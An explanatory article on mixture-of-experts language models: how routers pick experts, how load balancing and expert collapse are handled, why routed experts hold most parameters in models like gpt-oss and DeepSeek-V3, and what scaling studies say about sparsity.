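# Mixture-of-experts language models: why routed experts hold most of the weights, and what it takes to change them

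## What is a mixture-of-experts language model?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network for text in which most layers contain many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. For each piece of text, a small function called the router selects a few experts, and the others stay idle. The model can therefore store far more weights than it uses at any one moment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released as a preview in 2026, stores about 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 49 billion at a time, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Most of the leading open language models of 2026, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, use this design, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026).

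### Tokens, weights and the transformer layer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. DeepSeek-V4's list has about 128,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this with its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts in small steps. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token in its training text. For each weight, the gradient of the loss shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss.

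The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is called the hidden size. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a hidden size of 7,168 and 61 layers.

Nearly all current language models use transformer layers, which have two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text into the vector at the current position, so that a pronoun, for example, can pick up the name it refers to. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write the layer as two additions, leaving out the rescaling of the vector (normalization) that comes before each part:

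u = h + Attention(h and the vectors before it)

h′ = u + FFN(u)

Here h is the running vector as it enters the layer, h′ is the vector as it leaves, and FFN is the feed-forward block. Since both parts only add to the running vector, a token can skip a block and its vector still reaches the next layer intact. DeepSeek-V4 makes these additions in a more elaborate way, with a running state four times as wide, but each block still receives and returns a vector of length d.

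The feed-forward block in most recent models is of a gated type called SwiGLU. It has three matrices, named gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices each turn the vector of length d into an inner vector of length f. The block passes the gate's result through a smooth function, SiLU, which is close to zero for strongly negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. It then multiplies the two inner vectors position by position, and the down matrix turns the product back into a vector of length d:

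FFN(x) = down · ( SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x) )

The gate sets how much of the up value gets through at each of the f inner positions. Each of the three matrices holds d × f numbers, so the block has 3 × d × f weights. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all of these weights for every token.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer keeps the attention part and replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts, each with its own gate, up and down matrices. Here f is the width of one expert. Most experts are routed experts, which run only on the tokens the router sends them. Many models also have one or more shared experts, which run on every token. The layer processes a token with vector x in four steps.

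1. The router holds one vector wᵢ of length d for each routed expert. It multiplies x with each of these vectors and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, which gives every routed expert a score: sᵢ = sigmoid(wᵢ · x).
2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest. This is top-k routing.
3. It divides each of the k remaining scores by their sum. The results are the weights gᵢ, which add up to 1.
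4. It runs the chosen experts and the shared experts, and adds up their outputs.

With Eᵢ(x) for the output of routed expert i, the whole layer computes

y = (outputs of the shared experts) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the k chosen experts only. The model then adds y to the running vector, just as it would add the output of a single feed-forward block. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give the same equations for Trinity, a family of open models from the company Arcee AI, with one extra term in step 2 that serves to spread the load.

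The router selects experts separately for each token. Each MoE layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 17 in one layer is unrelated to expert 17 in the next.

The router and experts learn together from the same loss. The choice of experts in step 2 is all or nothing, so it provides no gradient for training the router. The router learns through the weights gᵢ instead. If a larger weight on expert 2's output would have lowered the loss, training raises expert 2's score for similar tokens. Experts that the router doesn't select for a token receive no gradient from that token.

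Any division of labour among the experts emerges in training; nobody assigns them subjects. The word "expert" can also refer to a whole model. In the later stages of training V4, DeepSeek first made separate "expert models" for mathematics, coding and other domains, then trained one final model to imitate them. These models are unrelated to the experts inside a layer.

### One token through a small layer

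This example uses invented numbers and a layer with four routed experts, one shared expert and k = 2. The hidden size is 2 so that the vectors fit on the page. The token's running vector is (2.0, −1.0). Its dot products with the four router vectors are −2.20, 0.41, −1.73 and −1.39, and the sigmoid turns these into the scores 0.10, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.20. Experts 2 and 4 have the highest scores. Their scores add up to 0.80, so their weights are 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 and 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

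| Expert | Score | Runs? | Weight | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed 1 | 0.10 | no | – | – | – |
| Routed 2 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | (1.0, −0.4) | (0.75, −0.30) |
| Routed 3 | 0.15 | no | – | – | – |
| Routed 4 | 0.20 | yes | 0.25 | (−0.2, 0.8) | (−0.05, 0.20) |
| Shared | – | always | 1 | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.50, 0.10) |

The contributions add up to (1.20, 0.00), and the running vector leaves the layer as (3.20, −1.00).

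This small layer stores five experts but ran only three of them. Developers usually quote two sizes for an MoE model, which reflect this difference. Total parameters are all the weights stored in the model. Active parameters are the weights used to process one token: the chosen routed experts, plus the parts that every token uses, such as attention, the shared experts and the routers. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. The next token may go to different experts, so the active parameters are not a fixed smaller model inside the large one. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each token goes to 6 of 384 routed experts in a layer, so a text of a thousand tokens produces 6,000 selections per layer, or about 16 per expert if the load is even.

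### From separate networks to a layer

The idea is older than the transformer. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Jacobs and others (1991) and Jordan and Jacobs (1994). In those systems the mixture was the entire model. A gate weighted the outputs of several networks, and all of them had to run because no weight was exactly zero. In 2013, Eigen and colleagues put several such mixtures inside one deep network, but every expert still ran.

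Shazeer's team at Google made the gate sparse. They placed an MoE layer between two LSTM layers (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) and computed only the top few experts for each token. In one series of tests, they kept the arithmetic at about 8 million operations per token and varied only the number of experts. Each expert had about a million weights, and four were active per token. With 4,096 experts, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, where lower is better) was 24% below that of models using the same amount of arithmetic per token. The experiment showed the advantage of the architecture, since storing more weights improved the model without increasing the number each token used.

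GShard, a 2020 Google system, applied the design to the transformer and sent each token to two experts. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) cut this to one. The router could still learn, although Shazeer had earlier conjectured that it would need to compare at least two experts. This works provided that the layer multiplies the expert's output by the router's probability for that expert among all the experts. Normalizing over only the chosen experts, as in step 3 above, would give a lone expert a weight of exactly 1 whatever its score, so the router would have nothing to learn from. In the paper's comparison, with 128 experts and the tightest limit on each expert's load, the one-expert model reached a set quality in 62.8 hours and the two-expert model in 80.1 hours. Fedus and his co-authors also trained models with up to a trillion parameters.

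Later developers mostly went back to using several experts per token. In December 2023, the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B, an open model whose router picks two of the eight experts in each layer. DeepSeekMoE came a month later, and DeepSeek-V4 and Trinity still follow its design.

### Few wide experts or many narrow ones

Dai and colleagues designed DeepSeekMoE to fix two problems they saw in layers with eight or sixteen large experts. First, because there are so few experts, each one receives many unrelated kinds of tokens and has to fit very different knowledge into the same matrices. Second, tokens of every kind need some common knowledge, so several experts end up learning the same things.

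To reduce the mixing of unrelated knowledge within an expert, DeepSeekMoE splits every expert into m narrower ones, each of width f / m, and selects m times as many for each token. This keeps the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic the same but increases the number of possible combinations. Choosing two experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing eight out of 64 allows 4,426,165,368. To reduce duplication between experts, DeepSeekMoE also sets some aside as shared experts, which process every token, and the router picks correspondingly fewer of the others. Common patterns then need only one copy, which leaves the routed experts more room for what is particular to some tokens. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of the shared expert to Rajbhandari and colleagues in 2022, who arrived at it for engineering reasons.

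The DeepSeek team first tested the design on small, nine-layer models trained on 100 billion tokens. Its model with 2 billion parameters did about as well as a 2.9-billion-parameter GShard model with 1.5 times the expert weights and computation. It also came close to a dense model with the same total number of parameters, whose performance the team regards as the upper limit for an MoE model. The team that invented the design ran these comparisons and trained the GShard models itself, but other laboratories have since widely adopted narrow experts. Shared experts have had a more mixed reception. Neither Mixtral nor gpt-oss, the pair of open models that OpenAI released in 2025, uses them.

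Wider experts are sometimes the better choice. Arcee's largest model has wider experts than its smaller models and uses fewer of them per token, because this coarser layout runs faster on the hardware.

| Model | Hidden size | Expert width | Routed experts per layer | Picked per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 1,024 | 256 | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| Trinity Mini | 2,048 | 1,024 | 128 | 8 | 1 |
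| Trinity Large | 3,072 | 3,072 | 256 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 2,048 | 256 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 3,072 | 384 | 6 | 1 |

Mixtral's router picks a quarter of the experts in a layer. In Trinity Large and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the share is one in 64.

### Keeping the load even

Without load balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed this in 2017 and explained it as a feedback loop in which an expert with a slight early advantage gets more tokens, improves by training on them, and so gets still more. The other experts barely train. At the extreme, the model stores hundreds of experts but uses only a handful, a failure called routing collapse.

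Uneven load also wastes hardware. Developers spread the experts of a large model over many processors, and a layer finishes only when the busiest processor does. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these two problems have partly opposed solutions. The model may need uneven specialization because some kinds of text are more common, but the hardware runs best when every expert gets the same number of tokens. DeepSeekMoE used a separate penalty for each problem, a small one to keep every expert in use and a larger one to even out the load between processors.

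Early systems also capped the number of tokens each expert could process. In the Switch Transformer, the cap is the number of tokens in the batch (the set of texts the model processes in one training step) divided by the number of experts and multiplied by a safety margin. With 10,000 tokens, 100 experts and a margin of 1.25, each expert can take 125 tokens. Any further tokens sent to that expert skip the block, which leaves their running vectors unchanged. Fedus and colleagues typically saw this happen to fewer than 1% of tokens.

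#### The auxiliary loss

For years the standard remedy against collapse was an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty that training minimizes along with the prediction loss. The version in the Switch Transformer is

penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens in the batch that went to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability that the router gave to that expert. With four experts and a perfectly even load, each product is ¼ × ¼ and the penalty is α × 4 × 4 × 1/16 = α. If all tokens go to one expert with probability 1, it is 4α. The fractions fᵢ come from counting and have no gradient, but the probabilities Pᵢ do, so training pushes probability away from the crowded experts in proportion to how crowded they are. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01 after trying values from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

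But this penalty also changes the weights that the model needs for predicting text. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained models with α at 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and zero. Small values let the routing collapse, while large ones kept the load even but made predictions clearly worse.

#### The bias adjustment

Their alternative leaves the loss unchanged and gives each routed expert a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The layer adds this bias to the expert's score when choosing the top k, but still computes the weights gᵢ from the original scores. After each training step, a rule lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer, always by the same amount (0.001 in their main tests).

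In the small layer above, suppose that expert 3 has been receiving too few tokens and its bias has risen to 0.10. Its selection score is now 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, which is higher than expert 4's 0.20. The layer runs experts 2 and 3 and weights them in proportion to their original scores, 0.60 and 0.15, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Expert 3 gets a token to learn from without a penalty that distorts the gradient.

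Wang and colleagues measure balance by the maximal violation, which is the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average. At 0, the load is perfectly even. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the maximal violation was 0.72 with the auxiliary loss, meaning the busiest expert handled 72% more than the average load, and 0.04 with the bias. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the bias reduced it from 0.52 to 0.04. Perplexity improved by less than 1%, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

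The rule uses the loads of past batches because the load of the current text depends on all of its tokens, including later ones, and a language model must not have access to tokens that come after the one it is predicting. An older method called expert choice, in which each expert selects a fixed number of tokens, balances the load perfectly but breaks this condition. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two experts per token, the assignments can leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

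Most recent open models use the bias, according to Hernanz, though many also keep a small auxiliary loss. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still uses only an auxiliary loss. Kimi K3 computes the biases directly from the distribution of the router's scores in the previous batch, because its developers found that adjusting them by a fixed step either adapts slowly or oscillates.

### Routing in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 combines the two methods. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the bias moves in steps of 0.001, and a very weak auxiliary loss is applied to each text separately, with a coefficient of 0.0001. The bias evens out the load over a whole batch, but the tokens of a single text could still be concentrated on a few experts.

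Two other parts of the routing differ from the scheme described so far. The first is the scoring function. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the sigmoid with the square root of softplus, where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The sigmoid flattens out just below 1, so it nearly erases differences between high raw values. Two experts with raw values of 4 and 9 get sigmoid scores of 0.98 and 1.00, and the layer would weight them almost equally. The new function gives them scores of about 2.0 and 3.0, so their weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

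The other change is that a fixed hash function, rather than a router, chooses the experts in the first three layers. The function maps each entry in the token list to certain experts, so the same token reaches the same experts in these layers whatever the context, and no routing preference can build up during training. DeepSeek-V3, the previous generation, had dense feed-forward blocks in these layers.

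Both arrangements avoid a known problem with the earliest MoE layers. Hernanz has gathered reports from a number of projects in which these layers were the hardest to balance. In the most striking case, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times after 12 trillion tokens, while the figure for the median layer stayed near 1.2.

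Hernanz's own experiments suggest one cause. He trained small models with 55 million and 108 million active parameters, using two optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. With the newer one, Muon, which many of the leading open models now use, the vectors entering the first router pointed partly the same way. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.4 in the smaller model, against 0.07 with the older AdamW. The component that the vectors share shifts the experts' scores in the same way for every token, and the bias took hundreds of steps to cancel this shift. During that time, the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share of tokens. When Hernanz subtracted the average vector from the router's input, the overload disappeared and the loss hardly changed.

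The explanation fits those runs well but cannot be complete. In some of his other runs, the biases in the first MoE layer spread even further apart although the vectors had no such common direction, and Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained with AdamW. His models also have roughly 50 to 2,000 times fewer active parameters than the large models whose training raised the question.

DeepSeek's training run was still unstable with an even load across experts. The loss repeatedly jumped, and the engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the MoE layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Two measures helped. One caps the values inside each expert. The other, anticipatory routing, chooses the experts for a training step using a slightly older copy of the weights, so that a sudden change in the model can't immediately change the routing too. It adds about 20% to the time per step, and the system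 turns it on only after the loss jumps. DeepSeek acknowledges that it is not yet known why the two measures work.

### Expert collapse in Trinity Large

Trinity Large, with 400 billion total parameters, is a well-documented case of collapse at scale. In the first runs, the loss fell as expected and the load across experts looked roughly even. Then the routing drifted, and the maximal violation, stable until then, rose suddenly. Some experts collapsed, and both the loss and the test results stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and adjusted the normalization in two ways. Each change helped for a while, but the problem kept coming back.

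Short of time, they then made six changes at once:

- a new rule for updating the biases;
- a return from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the main matrix multiplications;
- a penalty on large output values, known as z-loss;
- a weak auxiliary loss on each text, as in DeepSeek-V4;
- six dense layers at the start of the model, up from three;
- a mask that stops attention from reaching across into unrelated documents in the same training sequence.

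After that the load stayed balanced, and the model finished training on 17 trillion tokens without a single jump in the loss.

The original bias rule moves every bias by the same amount, however small the imbalance. An expert 1% over its share gets the same correction as one at five times its share, so the biases keep swinging around their proper values. Arcee's new rule addresses this by scaling the correction with the imbalance, up to a ceiling, and smoothing it over successive steps. The expert that is 1% over now gets about a fiftieth of the full correction, while the heavily overloaded one still gets nearly all of it.

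It is impossible to tell whether this rule rescued the run, because the team had no time to test the changes one by one. Wang and colleagues had tried a correction proportional to the imbalance, without a ceiling, in their model with 1 billion parameters. It made the load slightly more even but did not improve prediction quality. Arcee's engineers also tried a correction without a ceiling in preliminary tests. It evened out the load quickly but made training unstable later. The z-loss cannot explain the initial recovery, because its coefficient was zero at first due to a bug, and the team introduced a working version only in the middle of training.

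## Why do routed experts hold most of the parameters?

Routed experts hold most of the weights because they are the only part of the model that exists in dozens or hundreds of copies per layer. Since each expert has 3 × d × f weights, a model with L MoE layers and E routed experts in each of them holds

routed weights = 3 × L × E × d × f

The rest of the model hardly depends on E. The size of attention depends on the hidden size and on the number and size of the attention heads, the parallel units that compare a token with earlier ones. The embeddings are two tables, one that turns tokens into vectors at the start and one that turns the last vector into scores for the next token. Their size depends on the hidden size and the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The router grows with E, but each additional expert adds only one vector of d weights to it. The expert adds 3 × f times as many weights,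 a factor of several thousand in current large models.

The number of experts per token, k, affects only the active parameters, to which the routed experts contribute 3 × L × k × d × f. A developer can therefore raise E and make the model much larger while the arithmetic per token stays almost the same.

### A full count for gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) breaks down the parameters of both models, in billions:

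| Part | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks | 114.71 | 19.12 |
| Attention | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Input and output embeddings | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Total | 116.83 | 20.91 |
| Active per token | 5.13 | 3.61 |

The larger model has 36 layers with 128 routed experts each, no shared experts and a hidden size of 2,880. Dividing 114.71 billion by 36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880 gives an expert width of about 2,881, so f is also 2,880, with a little left over. The count is then:

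- one expert: 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 = 24.9 million weights
- one layer: 128 experts, or 3.19 billion weights
- the whole model: 36 layers, or 114.7 billion weights

The routed experts hold 98% of the 116.8 billion total parameters. The small remainder in the feed-forward row includes the routers, which have 128 × 2,880 weights per layer, or 13 million in all.

The attention part of a layer is only slightly larger than a single expert. It has 64 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads, all of dimension 64. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values and convert the result back to the hidden size hold 2,880 × (4,096 + 512 + 512 + 4,096) = 26.5 million weights, or 0.96 billion over 36 layers. The vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so each of the two embedding tables holds 201,088 × 2,880 = 0.58 billion weights.

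The same numbers give the active parameter count. Each token uses four experts in each of the 36 layers, or 4 × 36 × 24.9 million = 3.58 billion weights. Attention adds 0.96 billion, the output embedding 0.58 billion and the routers 0.01 billion, for a total of 5.13 billion. OpenAI leaves the input embedding out of this count because the model reads only one row of it per token.

If gpt-oss-120b had only four experts per layer (E = 4), all of them active, and were otherwise unchanged, the experts would hold about 63% of the weights. With 32 experts per layer they would hold 93%, and with 256 they would hold 99%. The first few dozen experts therefore account for most of the rise in the share, and adding more mainly makes the model bigger.

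The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, has the same vocabulary and experts of the same size, but only 24 layers with 32 experts each. Its routed experts hold 24 × 32 × 24.9 million = 19.1 billion weights, or 91% of the total. The embeddings are the same size in both models, but they make up 5.5% of this one and 1% of the larger one. The routed experts' share is even lower in models with fewer experts, a larger vocabulary or more dense layers.

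### DeepSeek-V3

According to DeepSeek's (2024) published configuration, DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. The first three are dense, and each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. The hidden size is 7,168, the expert width is 2,048, and k is 8.

Each expert holds 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44.0 million weights. The 58 × 256 = 14,848 routed experts together hold 653.9 billion of the model's 671 billion weights, or 97%. The 58 shared experts have the same shape and hold 2.6 billion. Attention has about 187 million weights per layer, based on its published dimensions, and the two embedding tables hold about 0.9 billion each. That leaves 1.3 billion for the three dense blocks and the routers.

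| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Embeddings | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Dense blocks and routers | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 671 | 36.6 |

DeepSeek rounds the active parameter count to 37 billion. Routed experts hold 97% of the model's parameters but only about 55% of those it uses for a token. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures are 98% and 70%. Attention and the other shared parts therefore make up a large share of the parameters used for every token, despite their small share of the total.

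The shared experts hold only 0.4% of the weights, yet *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models with shared experts did significantly better than models without them when only the shared fraction of the active experts was varied.

### The share in current models

The formula gives similar results for the large open models of 2026. In the table below, the first four columns of numbers come from the developers and the last two from the formula.

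| Model | Total | Active | Routed experts per layer | Picked per token | Weights in routed experts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 | 19.1 billion | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 128 | 4 | 114.7 billion | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 | 277 billion | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 654 billion | 97% |
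| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1.55 trillion | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2.72 trillion | 97% |

For Kimi K3, the formula needs the model's "latent" dimension in place of the hidden size d. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a hidden size of 7,168, a latent dimension of half that (3,584), an expert width of 3,072, 92 MoE layers and one dense layer. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that the routed experts work on a compressed version of the token's vector, while the shared experts work at full width. Using the latent dimension gives 2.72 trillion weights in the routed experts. Using the hidden size would give 5.4 trillion, almost twice the size of the whole model. The compression halves the size of each routed expert, and Moonshot AI used the saved parameters to add more of them.

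A shortcut works even without the widths. Apart from the input embedding, the weights that a token does not use all belong to routed experts that the router did not pick. These make up a fraction (E − k) / E of all routed weights, so

routed weights ≈ (total − active) × E / (E − k)

For DeepSeek-V3, this gives (671 − 37) × 256 / 248, or about 654 billion, the same as the direct count. When E and k are unknown too, total minus active still gives a lower bound on the routed experts' parameters, within the small error from the input embedding. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so its routed experts hold at least about 96% of the weights. For Mistral Large 3, with 673 billion total and 41 billion active, the bound is about 94%. Half of the 75 MoE models in Raschka's list use at most 5.5% of their weights for each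 token.

Some recent models also store many of their weights in lookup tables. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a core of 125 billion parameters and 51 billion more in an n-gram embedding, a table of vectors that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in a lookup memory called Engram. Even if its main network consisted entirely of routed experts, they would hold at most 74% of the model's weights. Like routed experts, lookup tables add weights with very little extra arithmetic per token. If more developers adopt them, the routed share of 97% or 98% may prove typical only of models from 2024 to 2026.

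### Why developers accept so many idle weights

Training a language model takes about 6 × A × D arithmetic operations, where A is the number of active parameters, which excludes idle weights, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per active weight, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations per active weight.

DeepSeek reports that training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, took 180,000 processor-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million hours for the 14.8 trillion tokens of the main training stage. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model scored higher on most benchmarks than Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 11 times as many active parameters. It scored 61.6% against 49.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 64.4% against 52.8% on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions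 from many subjects. The dense model was slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The two companies used different training data and methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the architecture.

The two DeepSeek-V4 models suggest that additional weights help more with factual recall than with reasoning. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as V4-Flash and 3.8 times as many active ones. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the Pro base model scored 55.2% and the Flash base model 30.1%, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Pro scored 87.5% and Flash 86.9%. DeepSeek attributes the finished Flash model's weaker knowledge to its smaller size. But size is only one factor, since V4-Flash also beat the older DeepSeek-V3.2 on SimpleQA Verified, 30.1% to 28.3%, with less than half the weights. DeepSeek credits better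 data, architecture and training for gains of this kind.

### More experts for the same training budget

Scaling studies separate these factors by training many small models on the same data and fitting a formula to their losses. The main variable is sparsity, the fraction of the model that is not used for a given token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of routed experts that the router does not pick, S = (E − k) / E. By this measure, gpt-oss-20b has a sparsity of 0.875 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 0.984.

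The team at Apple trained models of different sizes and sparsities with the same number of operations, and repeated this for several such compute budgets. At every budget, loss fell as sparsity rose. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters. Each token therefore took fewer operations, so the sparse models could train on more text within the same budget. The advantage of sparsity did not shrink as the budget grew.

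Abnar and colleagues extend the usual scaling formula for dense models with two terms for sparsity:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + d / ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the training text grow, and e is the loss that remains however large they get. The third and fourth terms are the loss added by sparsity, which rises as the active fraction, 1 − S, gets smaller. Within the range the team tested, a larger N and D reduced the loss by more than sparsity added whenever the total size was free to grow.

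Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion from more than 280 training runs, using models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. They varied the number of experts and sent each token to one of them, as in the Switch Transformer. By their formula, the best dense model for a budget of 10²² operations has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters, trains on 136.9 billion tokens, and has a lower predicted loss.

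An influential earlier study by Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that routed models are more efficient only up to a certain size. Ludziejewski's team points out that Clark's experiments kept the amount of training text fixed. Under that limit, a larger model gains less from additional experts because they don't have enough text to learn from. When the amount of text can grow, adding experts continues to help.

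The company behind Kimi K3 ran a similar test for its previous model, Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports the experiment, which Guo (2025) reproduces. The developers fixed the number of active routed experts at eight, with one shared expert, and varied only the total number of experts. Models with more experts, and therefore greater sparsity, performed better. Kimi K2 has 48 times as many routed experts as it uses for a token, and Kimi K3 has 56 times as many.

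### Where the gain runs out

If loss keeps falling with sparsity, the best model for a given number of operations is the sparsest one available. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, confirmed this pattern and then looked for a practical limit. The Amazon researchers fitted a formula to training runs with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They define sparsity as 1 − active / total, counting all weights rather than experts. For a fixed number of operations, predicted loss kept falling until sparsity reached about 0.985, the edge of their data. They do not expect it to keep falling all the way to 1, because the formula's penalty terms grow without limit as sparsity approaches 1.

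A company that trains a model pays for processor time, though, and sparse models use that time less efficiently. Tokens have to travel between the processors that hold different experts, and when there are many experts, each receives only a small batch of tokens, so the matrix multiplications are small and inefficient. Sarkar and colleagues estimated these losses with a performance model built from measurements on Nvidia B200 processors. On 512 processors, the sparsest configuration in one comparison took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one. Splitting the experts into narrower ones multiplied the time by up to 2.66.

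When the budget was measured in processor time, the best sparsity was between 0.915 and 0.963, meaning that the best models used between 3.7% and 8.5% of their weights for each token. Budgets ranged from 10 to 40 days of training and from 128 to 1,024 processors, and larger budgets did not consistently favour sparser models. For 256 processors over 20 days, the recommended model had 14.5 billion active parameters, a sparsity of 0.956 and two active experts out of 96 per layer. A denser alternative would have completed over 50% more useful operations in the same time, yet its predicted loss was higher.

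More than half of the models in Raschka's list fall in the same range. Kimi K3, at 3.7%, is at the lower edge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 3.1%, is sparser still. This agreement is some support for the range, but not proof, because the range comes from predictions, and the recommended 20-day run is about 150 times larger than the largest run used to fit the formula. The range also depends on one type of processor, eight to a machine, and on Amazon's training software. Faster connections between processors would make sparser models more attractive.

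Sarkar and colleagues also trained four configurations from a smaller search, and their measured processor efficiency followed the predicted order. The two leading models had 250 billion and 126 billion total parameters. The smaller one, which had fewer active parameters and narrower experts, needed fewer operations to reach a given loss for much of the training. The larger one overtook it earlier when training was measured in processor time instead of operations. The final difference between them was small enough to be noise. Both models left over 95% of their weights unused for each token, so comparing them cannot show which level of sparsity is best.

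### When memory is the limit

The comparisons so far put no limit on the model's total size. If memory is limited, an MoE model has to match a dense model of the same total size. Dai and colleagues treated such a dense model as the upper limit on DeepSeekMoE's performance. This is reasonable if both models train on the same text, but with the same number of training operations, the MoE model can train on more text.

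Ludziejewski and colleagues tested this with models of 1.1 billion total parameters. They compared a dense model with MoE models that had two and four experts, all trained with the same number of operations. The MoE models needed 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, so they could train on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as much text. Both reached a lower loss than the dense model, even when the dense model had trained for longer than is normally efficient. From these results and their fitted formula, the researchers derive a rule of thumb for up to eight experts. An MoE model with E experts beats a dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens, assuming the dense model trained on the most efficient amount of text for its size.

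The advantage disappears when memory is small and the training budget is large. The table shows the number of experts that gives the lowest predicted loss under each of three memory limits. A value of 1 means a dense model. The limits include the model's working memory for a text of 16,000 tokens.

| Training operations | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
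| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A rough calculation explains the dense results. At two bytes per weight, a model that fits into 24 GB can have at most 12 billion weights. With 10²³ operations, a dense model of that size can train on 10²³ / (6 × 12 billion), or about 1.4 trillion tokens. That is more than 100 tokens per weight, compared with about five for the dense model that the formula gives for 10²² operations. After so much text, further tokens improve the model very little. Leaving most of the weights idle would allow training on even more text, but the model does better if every token uses all its weights.

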